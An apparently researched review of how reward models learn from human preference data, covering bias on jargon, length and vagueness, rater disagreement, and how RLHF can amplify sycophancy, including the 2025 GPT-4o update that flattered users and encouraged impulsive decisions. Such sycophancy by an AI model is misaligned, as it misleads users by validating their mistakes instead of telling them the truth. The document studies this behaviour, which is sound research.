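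Noise can't explain the difference on jargon, however. Random votes would pull people's rate toward 50%, and it was 20.9%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the features with the choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so on average people slightly disliked what the reward model liked. This difference in sign matters more than the ratio, which they describe by calling the features nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. The averages also hide differences between features, because people liked structure and disliked jargon.

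### Whose choices the reward models learned

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find out where the models' preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe these choices as human and conclude that reward models exaggerate patterns in human data.

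Most of the labels did not come from people. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes assembling the collection from HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, WildGuardMix and four Magpie datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings of the answers |
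| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule: refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones |

ArmoRM therefore labeled 73% of the pairs, and people rated the answers in only 9%. The four reward models were trained on a later version of the collection. According to 5radar's *Skywork Reward Preference 80K*, a copy of the dataset's description, that version omits 4,957 of the Magpie pairs, which lowers ArmoRM's share to 71%. If the 2,500 pairs were a random sample, about 230 of them had human ratings.

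The 65.5% thus mainly reflects ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM had scored five answers to each Magpie question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. Half of the selected questions were about mathematics and another 14% about programming, where a structured answer may be easier to follow. ArmoRM may have learned its preferences partly from people, but that is a much weaker link than the comparison requires. When a Skywork reward model disagrees with workers on Prolific, it hasn't necessarily failed to learn its raters' preferences, because it had few raters. Its agreement with the workers about lists also doesn't show that it learned to favor lists from people.

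The same problem affects other experiments with this dataset. In Christian and colleagues' Skywork runs, both networks learned from identical labels, so the results still show that reward models inherit values from their base models. But those labels mostly record another model's preferences. The successor dataset in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also mixes sources, combining human supervision with language-model judges that follow human guidance.

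The training labels explain the reward models' preferences about jargon better than those about length and vagueness. The labels slightly favored jargon, the reward models were almost neutral, and the Prolific workers rejected it, so the models were closer to their labels than to the workers. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length and vagueness correlated with the training labels about as they did with people's choices between edited answers, yet the reward models chose the longer and vaguer versions in most pairs. The labels' overall correlation with length or vagueness therefore can't explain those choices. The base model might explain them, or the reward models may have been responding to something else that the edits changed.

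A small amount of new training data could change these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature in which the answer with more of the feature always lost. Afterward, the models chose jargon 26 points less often and vagueness 30 points less often, and their conflict with people fell by 17 and 23 points, respectively. On structure and sycophancy, where the models had already chosen the edited version about as often as people did, conflict rose by 4 or 5 points. Those increases are within the margin of error, though one would expect penalizing a feature that people don't mind to increase conflict.

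### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy depends on the user as well as the answer, because the same sentence can flatter one person and contradict another. Early evidence that raters reward it came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were similar. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices:

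P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Sharma and colleagues used a Bayesian version that keeps each weight α near zero unless the data support a larger one. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With the other features equal, having more of one feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them may win because it is correct. The regression can separate agreement from accuracy only as well as GPT-4 could judge which answer was true.

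Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which each prompt stated one of 266 misconceptions and the sycophantic answer argued for it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored that answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

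The 95% figure may reflect the sycophantic answers' greater detail as much as their agreement with the user, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. Each sycophantic answer was also the one a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096, and this selection method favors answers that reward models tend to overrate. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so those who chose a false answer probably did so because they found it convincing, not because they enjoyed being agreed with.

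Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often justified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly each answer validated the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. Raters chose the more validating answer in 35.5% of HH-RLHF pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, compared with 8.6 for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and 1.5 for Community Alignment. Excluding pairs where both answers validated the user equally, raters chose the more validating one 59%, 59% and 52% of the time, respectively.

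Much of this advantage came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and LMArena. A reward model could still learn from such pairs that agreement is good in general, and then favor it even when the user is wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

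In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, which looks more like indifference than a preference for it. The reward models chose it slightly less often. Despite these similar rates, the models and the majority disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. The edits were fairly mild because the researchers had told GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective without overdoing it.

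The chatbots acting as judges chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time. They had only a short instruction to pick the better response and no training to predict these raters. Developers who replace raters with such judges could therefore introduce a preference for agreement that people don't share. The three chatbots are now several generations old, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related risk in 2026. They had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading rules, then trained a small Llama chatbot on the resulting scores. Rules that emphasized these values led to about three points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played them down.

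### Thumbs-up ratings as a training target

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and learned from it how users' ratings can affect a chatbot. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not measure the effect of the ratings separately, and the update also changed how the chatbot used memory and newer data. OpenAI had first said that it focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

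Adding a reward can reverse the chatbot's incentives even when none of the individual rewards is new or extreme. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a candid one, while the thumbs-based reward scores it 0.8 points above. If the thumbs-based reward counts half as much as the main one, the candid answer leads by 0.1. If both count equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.3. In the second case, an analyst of the combined score would find a positive weight on flattery, but the sign of that weight would depend on how the developers had mixed the rewards as well as on what users liked.

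OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem, and they included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small test seemed to like it. Ratings had helped to create the problem, so more ratings of this kind couldn't expose it, much as one would expect from the early warning about reusing the same labelers.

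These users rated replies to their own messages, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' workers judged flattery aimed at someone else. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward model will be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it.

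Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data give this conjecture mixed support. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, LMArena voters, who write their own prompts, favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points. HH-RLHF workers, who were told to judge as if they had written the requests, favored it by 3.4 points. But Community Alignment annotators, who also started their own conversations, slightly favored the less validating answer. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so authorship may not explain these results.

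### From a small preference to a large one

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how training can enlarge a slight preference for agreement. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 54% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model converts this into a lead of

ln(0.54 / 0.46) = 0.16 points.

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty β multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.16/β). If the starting chatbot agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise about fivefold and the chatbot agrees 68% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 91% of the time. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, so a chatbot's behavior after training is a poor measure of how strongly people preferred agreement.

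For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues had chatbots write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several new answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement, and more truthful on the rest.

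Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open language models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. People's preferences could also have affected the earlier stages, for instance if the example conversations came from chatbots that had been trained on ratings. But an analyst who finds a sycophantic chatbot can't assume that its reward model, or the raters behind it, favored sycophancy.

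### Why a reward model and raters might disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify slight tendencies in their training data. Some of the apparent amplification comes from how skew counts choices. If a reward model correctly learns that a structured answer wins 65.5% of the time, it will score the structured answer 0.64 points higher whenever the answers are otherwise equal, and so will choose it in every such pair. Its skew will be 100%, although its predicted probability is correct. Taking the majority of three raters also exaggerates their preference, but only from 65.5% to 72.5%. Comparing the model's predicted probability with the share of raters who chose each answer would avoid this problem.

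Real amplification is still possible. A network may rely on a feature more than the labels justify because the feature is easy to detect. But amplification strengthens a preference without reversing it, so it can't by itself explain why reward models mostly chose longer answers when the raters mostly chose shorter ones. If the raters who judged the edits had the same preferences as the labelers, something else must have reversed the preference.

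Differences between the judges better explain the disagreement over jargon. ArmoRM labeled most of the training pairs, while the people in the experiment were Prolific workers reading answers to other people's questions. For vagueness, the human judges were researchers who knew the field and what they were testing. Human preferences differ even between datasets, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results on invalid moral claims show. A reward model could therefore match its labelers' preferences perfectly but not those of new raters.

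The edits may also have changed more than one feature. In the example of vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the vague answer is a series of short headed points, while the specific one is written in paragraphs. Reward models that give structured answers higher scores might have favored the vague answer for its format. For jargon, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write one version for technically proficient readers and the other for a general audience. People who preferred the plainer version may have been choosing the one meant for them, and might not mind an ordinary technical term in an unedited answer.

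Testing unedited answers avoids the problem of awkward edits, but the way pairs are selected can also lower agreement. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on real LMArena pairs in which the voter had chosen the shorter, less formatted answer. The models agreed with the voter on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. If 70% of voters preferred the longer, formatted answer in every pair, a model that always chose it would be right as often as possible on the full set but would score 0% on the selected pairs. The differences between the models are more informative because all five were tested on the same pairs, and some evidently follow style much more closely than others.

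### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a reward model whose labelers are available for further questions. They could recruit a pool of raters, have half of them compare ordinary pairs of answers, and train a reward model only on that half's choices. The other half and a second pool recruited elsewhere would judge new pairs. Some of these pairs would be double rewrites that differ in one feature, and others would be unedited answers to the same prompt that differ mainly in that feature.

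The researchers would then compare the model's predicted probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer. If the model amplifies its raters' preferences, its probabilities will be on the same side of 50% as the first pool's shares but farther from 50%, for both edited and unedited pairs. If the mismatch comes from using different raters, the model will match the first pool on both kinds of pair but not match the second pool. If it comes from the edits, the model will match the first pool on unedited pairs but not on edited ones.

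More than one explanation may hold, and the explanations may differ between features, as existing results on jargon and length suggest. With 400 independent judgments in each group, the difference between two groups' shares has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a ten-point gap would be easy to detect. Training the reward model from two different base models would show how much of any remaining gap comes from pretraining. For sycophancy, some raters should also judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, because people may react differently to flattery meant for them.

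## Whose judgment is explained when raters disagree?

When 60% of people choose one answer and 40% choose the other, they may all share a slight preference and choose inconsistently, or they may belong to two groups with firm, opposite preferences. A reward model learns from the pooled choices, which can look the same in both cases, so an explanation of the model may describe an average preference that no rater holds.

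### A weight that no rater holds

Suppose that raters compare pairs of otherwise equal answers, one with a list and one without. For 60% of the raters, a list adds one point to an answer's score. For the other 40%, it subtracts one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group chooses the list 73.1% of the time and the second group 26.9%, so lists win

0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.546

of all comparisons. A single model fits these choices best with a weight of ln(0.546 / 0.454), or about 0.18. An analyst would conclude that raters slightly prefer lists, but every rater has an opinion more than five times as strong, and 40% have the opposite one. If the two groups were the same size, the weight would be 0, which looks exactly like indifference.

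The fitted weight is also a little below the raters' true average weight of 0.2. The gap grows as opinions get stronger. Weights of +3 and −3 would average 0.6, but the pooled choices would give a weight of only 0.37.

Collecting two choices from the same rater would help reveal the split. In a uniform population where everyone had a weight of 0.18, a rater who judged two different pairs would make the same choice about lists both times in 50% of cases, compared with 61% in the divided population. Single choices from more raters would not reveal the split, because the uniform population would also choose lists 54.6% of the time.

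### How much of a rating belongs to the rater

Differences between raters can account for more of the variation in ratings than differences between the things they rate. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analyzed two datasets with more than 2,000 managers each. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. Raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one dataset and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%. Most of the rest was random error.

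One person's ratings of a manager could rise or fall together, without matching anyone else's, because the rater is strict, shows a halo effect, or watched the manager handle a crisis that nobody else saw. Constant strictness would cancel out in a paired comparison, so these figures probably overstate how much of a preference label is due to the rater.

### Shared and private taste

To separate a rater's taste from random slips, researchers can ask the same people to rate the same items twice. The psychologist Hönekopp introduced a way of analyzing such ratings in 2006, in a study of facial attractiveness. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, explain how it works. Shared taste is the variance between items on which raters agree, V(item). Private taste is the variance that depends on the particular combination of rater and item and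 reappears in the second session, V(rater × item). The beholder index is the private part as a share of the two:

V(rater × item) / (V(rater × item) + V(item)).

This version leaves out severity. Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgments of attractiveness.

Leder and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks, then repeat the ratings a week later. Some rated by their own taste, and their index of private taste was 0.36 for faces and 0.74 for artworks. The others had to guess what people in general would like, much as InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what customers wanted, and their indices were 0.27 and 0.68. Instructions can therefore change how much private taste ends up in the ratings.

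Averages hide this kind of disagreement. The ratings two women gave the artworks typically correlated at only about 0.2, but the average rating had a reliability of 0.92. With a correlation of 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula also gives a reliability of 0.92 for the average of 47 raters, about half of the 95 women.

In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) asked ten students to rate how much each person in 200 photographs resembled the student's own mother or father, a judgment that should be almost entirely private. For unfamiliar faces, two students' ratings correlated at 0.08 on average. Even with agreement this low, the average rating from about 100 raters would have a reliability of 0.90. A network could learn to predict that average quite accurately, but an explanation of its scores would not describe any rater's parents.

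Other groups of ten students rated other traits. For unfamiliar faces, private taste made up 18% of the combined variance for age, 21% for masculinity, 31% for attractiveness, 41% for trustworthiness and 55% for dominance. These estimates are rough because the groups were small. The students also gave both ratings in one sitting, so some may have remembered their first answers.

The review *Face evaluation* puts the shared part much lower for trustworthiness, attributing less than 10% of the meaningful variance to the faces. One reason may be that it treats a person's general tendency to trust faces as private variance, while the index above leaves that tendency out. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that the rating scale also matters, with more shared variance when people answered yes or no.

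These studies all found that people agree more about visible qualities, such as age or masculinity, than about character. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in about 700,000 ratings from some 7,000 people.

Average ratings can agree strongly even when individual raters differ. According to *Face evaluation*, average trustworthiness ratings from 11 world regions had pairwise correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. But models built from one person's trustworthiness ratings predicted that person's ratings of new faces better than models built from other people's ratings did. For masculinity, it made no difference whose ratings the researchers used. Peterson and colleagues' models of synthetic faces predict average ratings, so a change that makes a face look more trustworthy on average may make it look less trustworthy to a particular viewer.

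### Predicting the panel and predicting a person

A model's predictions can correlate with the average rating more strongly than groups of raters correlate with each other. *Learning to see people like people* (Song, Atalla and colleagues, 2017) reports this result for nearly all of 40 traits.

The researchers used 2,222 photographs of faces, each rated by 15 people. When they randomly split each face's raters into groups of seven and eight, the two groups' average trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.62. The model's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the average trustworthiness rating from all 15 people.

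As Song and colleagues acknowledge, the two correlations measure different things, so the model's higher correlation does not show that it predicts the raters better than they predict each other. The human correlation compares two noisy averages, each of seven or eight ratings. The model's correlation compares predictions that contain no rater noise with an average of 15 ratings, which is less noisy than either half. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.62 between halves implies a reliability of 2 × 0.62 / 1.62 = 0.77 for the full panel. That puts the noise ceiling at 0.87, and the model reaches 83% of it.

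The same figures imply a correlation of only about 0.18 between two individual raters and about 0.35 between the model and one rater. The model would therefore leave about 88% of the variance in that person's ratings unexplained. Some of this variance comes from mistakes and some from personal taste, but a noise ceiling based on agreement between raters counts both as noise.

In a study by Kramer and colleagues, students rated the dominance of unfamiliar faces twice. A student's first and second ratings correlated at 0.62, while two different students' ratings correlated at 0.37. A perfect model of the average rater could therefore explain only about 37% of the variance in one student's ratings, compared with about 62% for a perfect model of that student.

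### Pooled choices as votes

When there are more than two answers, pooling raters' choices can change which answer ranks first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers.

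The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs and a model that can give each answer any score. Leaving aside a small technical term, the loss is lowest when every answer A satisfies

sum of σ(r(A) − r(b)) over all other answers b = sum of P(A chosen over b) over all other answers b.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A actually gets. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answers with the highest scores must have the most actual wins.

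Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model scores B about 0.3 points above A, so it predicts that B will win 57% of their comparisons, but A actually wins 60%. Without C in the dataset, A would come first. An explanation of B's lead over A would therefore depend partly on C, an answer that nobody ranks first.

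Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority in the example pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. An explanation of the resulting scores would partly describe the raters' tactics.

Borda counts also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it has an average benefit of

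0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2,

but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so a reward model scores them 1.39 points lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The two rankings do agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

They also developed models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with wider ranges where hidden context matters more. They tested these models on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers' text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both. They could therefore detect the mixture of standards without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed.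 But random rating errors would also widen the ranges, so a wide range doesn't prove that raters hold different views.

### Individual weights for lists and paragraphs

To find out who disagrees, researchers need to know which choices came from the same person. Community Alignment includes this information, and Movva and colleagues used it to extend their regression on named features by giving each annotator a separate weight for a feature. These weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ, so a larger τ means that annotators differ more on that feature.

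They first fitted a regression to each annotator's choices, then estimated τ after allowing for the error in each fit. Without that correction, this error would look like a difference in taste. For example, if the fitted weights had a standard deviation of 0.58 and each had a standard error of 0.40, the real spread would be √(0.58² − 0.40²) = 0.42.

| Feature | Average weight (β) | Spread (τ) | Annotators with the opposite preference |
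|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose instead of an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| No discussion of food | +0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last column is calculated from the rounded figures beside it, assuming a normal distribution. Movva and colleagues themselves estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, but this figure depends on the shape they assumed for the distribution and is not a count of people. For food, the 39% hardly matters, because nearly all the weights are close to zero. Annotators seem indifferent to food, whereas they are divided over paragraphs.

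Some of the variation between annotators may come from what they asked about. Annotators started their own conversations, so someone who requested recipes may have found lists more useful than someone who wanted to discuss grief. Giving everyone the same prompts would separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

Movva and colleagues also checked whether individual weights improve predictions. They adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using up to 16 of an annotator's conversations, and tested it on that person's other conversations. AUC rose by up to 1.1%, so differences between annotators on this feature help predict their new choices, but only slightly.

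### The average, the group or the individual

A developer who trains one chatbot for everyone has good reason to explain the average judgment, as long as the explanation also reports the spread. The developer can estimate the average from many raters who each give one judgment, but measuring how divided people are over a particular answer takes many judgments of that answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs. With 25 choices, an even split has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the data can distinguish a divided pair from a nearly unanimous one, but not a 60–40 split from an even one.

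To explain a group's judgments, researchers need information about the raters and enough raters in each group. Movva and colleagues tested whether a separate adjustment for each group improved the regression, and found features whose weights varied with country, gender or politics. But a group's average can hide differences between its members, just as the overall average can. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that simple demographics such as race and gender do not predict people's individual preferences when they judge faces.

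Individual explanations need many choices from each person, or a way to combine a few choices with what is known about everyone else. Statisticians call the second approach partial pooling. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to raters who use rating scales differently. The standard formula gives a person's own estimate a share of

τ² / (τ² + V),

where V is the squared standard error of that estimate, and gives the rest to the average. Suppose that an annotator's own choices suggest a weight of +0.50 on paragraphs, with a standard error of 0.40. Using the Community Alignment figures, the annotator's estimate gets a share of 0.52, and the combined weight is

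−0.37 + 0.52 × (0.50 + 0.37) = 0.08.

Four times as many choices would halve the standard error and raise the combined weight to 0.34. For the food feature, which has a spread of 0.07, the individual estimate would get just a 3% share at the original standard error. An analyst therefore needs much less data to describe individual raters on features where they differ a lot.

### Disagreement as error or as information

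Treating disagreement as error makes sense when raters can't reproduce their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had slightly preferred one answer picked the same side three days later in 17 of 29 cases, which is not reliably better than chance, so the researchers left slight preferences out of their tests of models. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM annotator who had given scores of both 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Individual weights fitted to choices like these would mostly describe noise.

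The opposing argument is that averaging discards real differences between raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators may disagree because a text is ambiguous, they interpret it differently, or they have different values. It warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can lose this information if they select a single target from several acceptable answers. Similarly, in research on job ratings, *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that differences between ratings from bosses, peers and subordinates may reflect equally valid perspectives on a manager's work.

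When there is no objective answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the results, instead of scoring it against the majority. Suppose that 60% of raters find one joke funny and 90% find another funny. A model that labels both jokes funny scores 100% against the majority, but averages 75% against individual raters. Under the recommended method, labeling the first joke unfunny would lower the model's score on that joke from 60% to 40%, while labeling the second unfunny would lower its score on that joke from 90% to 10%. Under majority scoring, the two mistakes would count equally.

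### Asking the same people again

Re-rating can show how much of a disagreement is stable. Suppose again that 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B. If every rater has a 60% chance of choosing A on each occasion, a rater will make the same choice twice in

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of cases. If the raters belong to two firm camps, they will repeat their choices every time. Two different raters will agree 52% of the time in both cases, so the difference between self-agreement and agreement with others indicates how much of the disagreement is stable. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output again, so researchers would usually have to collect new data.

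If raters repeat the task during the same tiring shift, researchers could mistake a temporary strain, of the kind *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes, for a lasting preference. Researchers could have some raters repeat the task within the hour and others on a different day, under different conditions. They would also need to include enough other items to make the first choices hard to remember.

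A stable preference can rest on a mistake. A rater who takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy may choose the same wrong answer every week, and researchers who relied only on repeat ratings would mistake this error for personal taste. If the facts can be checked, researchers could show the rater which answer is correct and ask them to choose again. A rater who switches was probably trying to pick the accurate answer, while one who still chooses the confident answer may like how it sounds.
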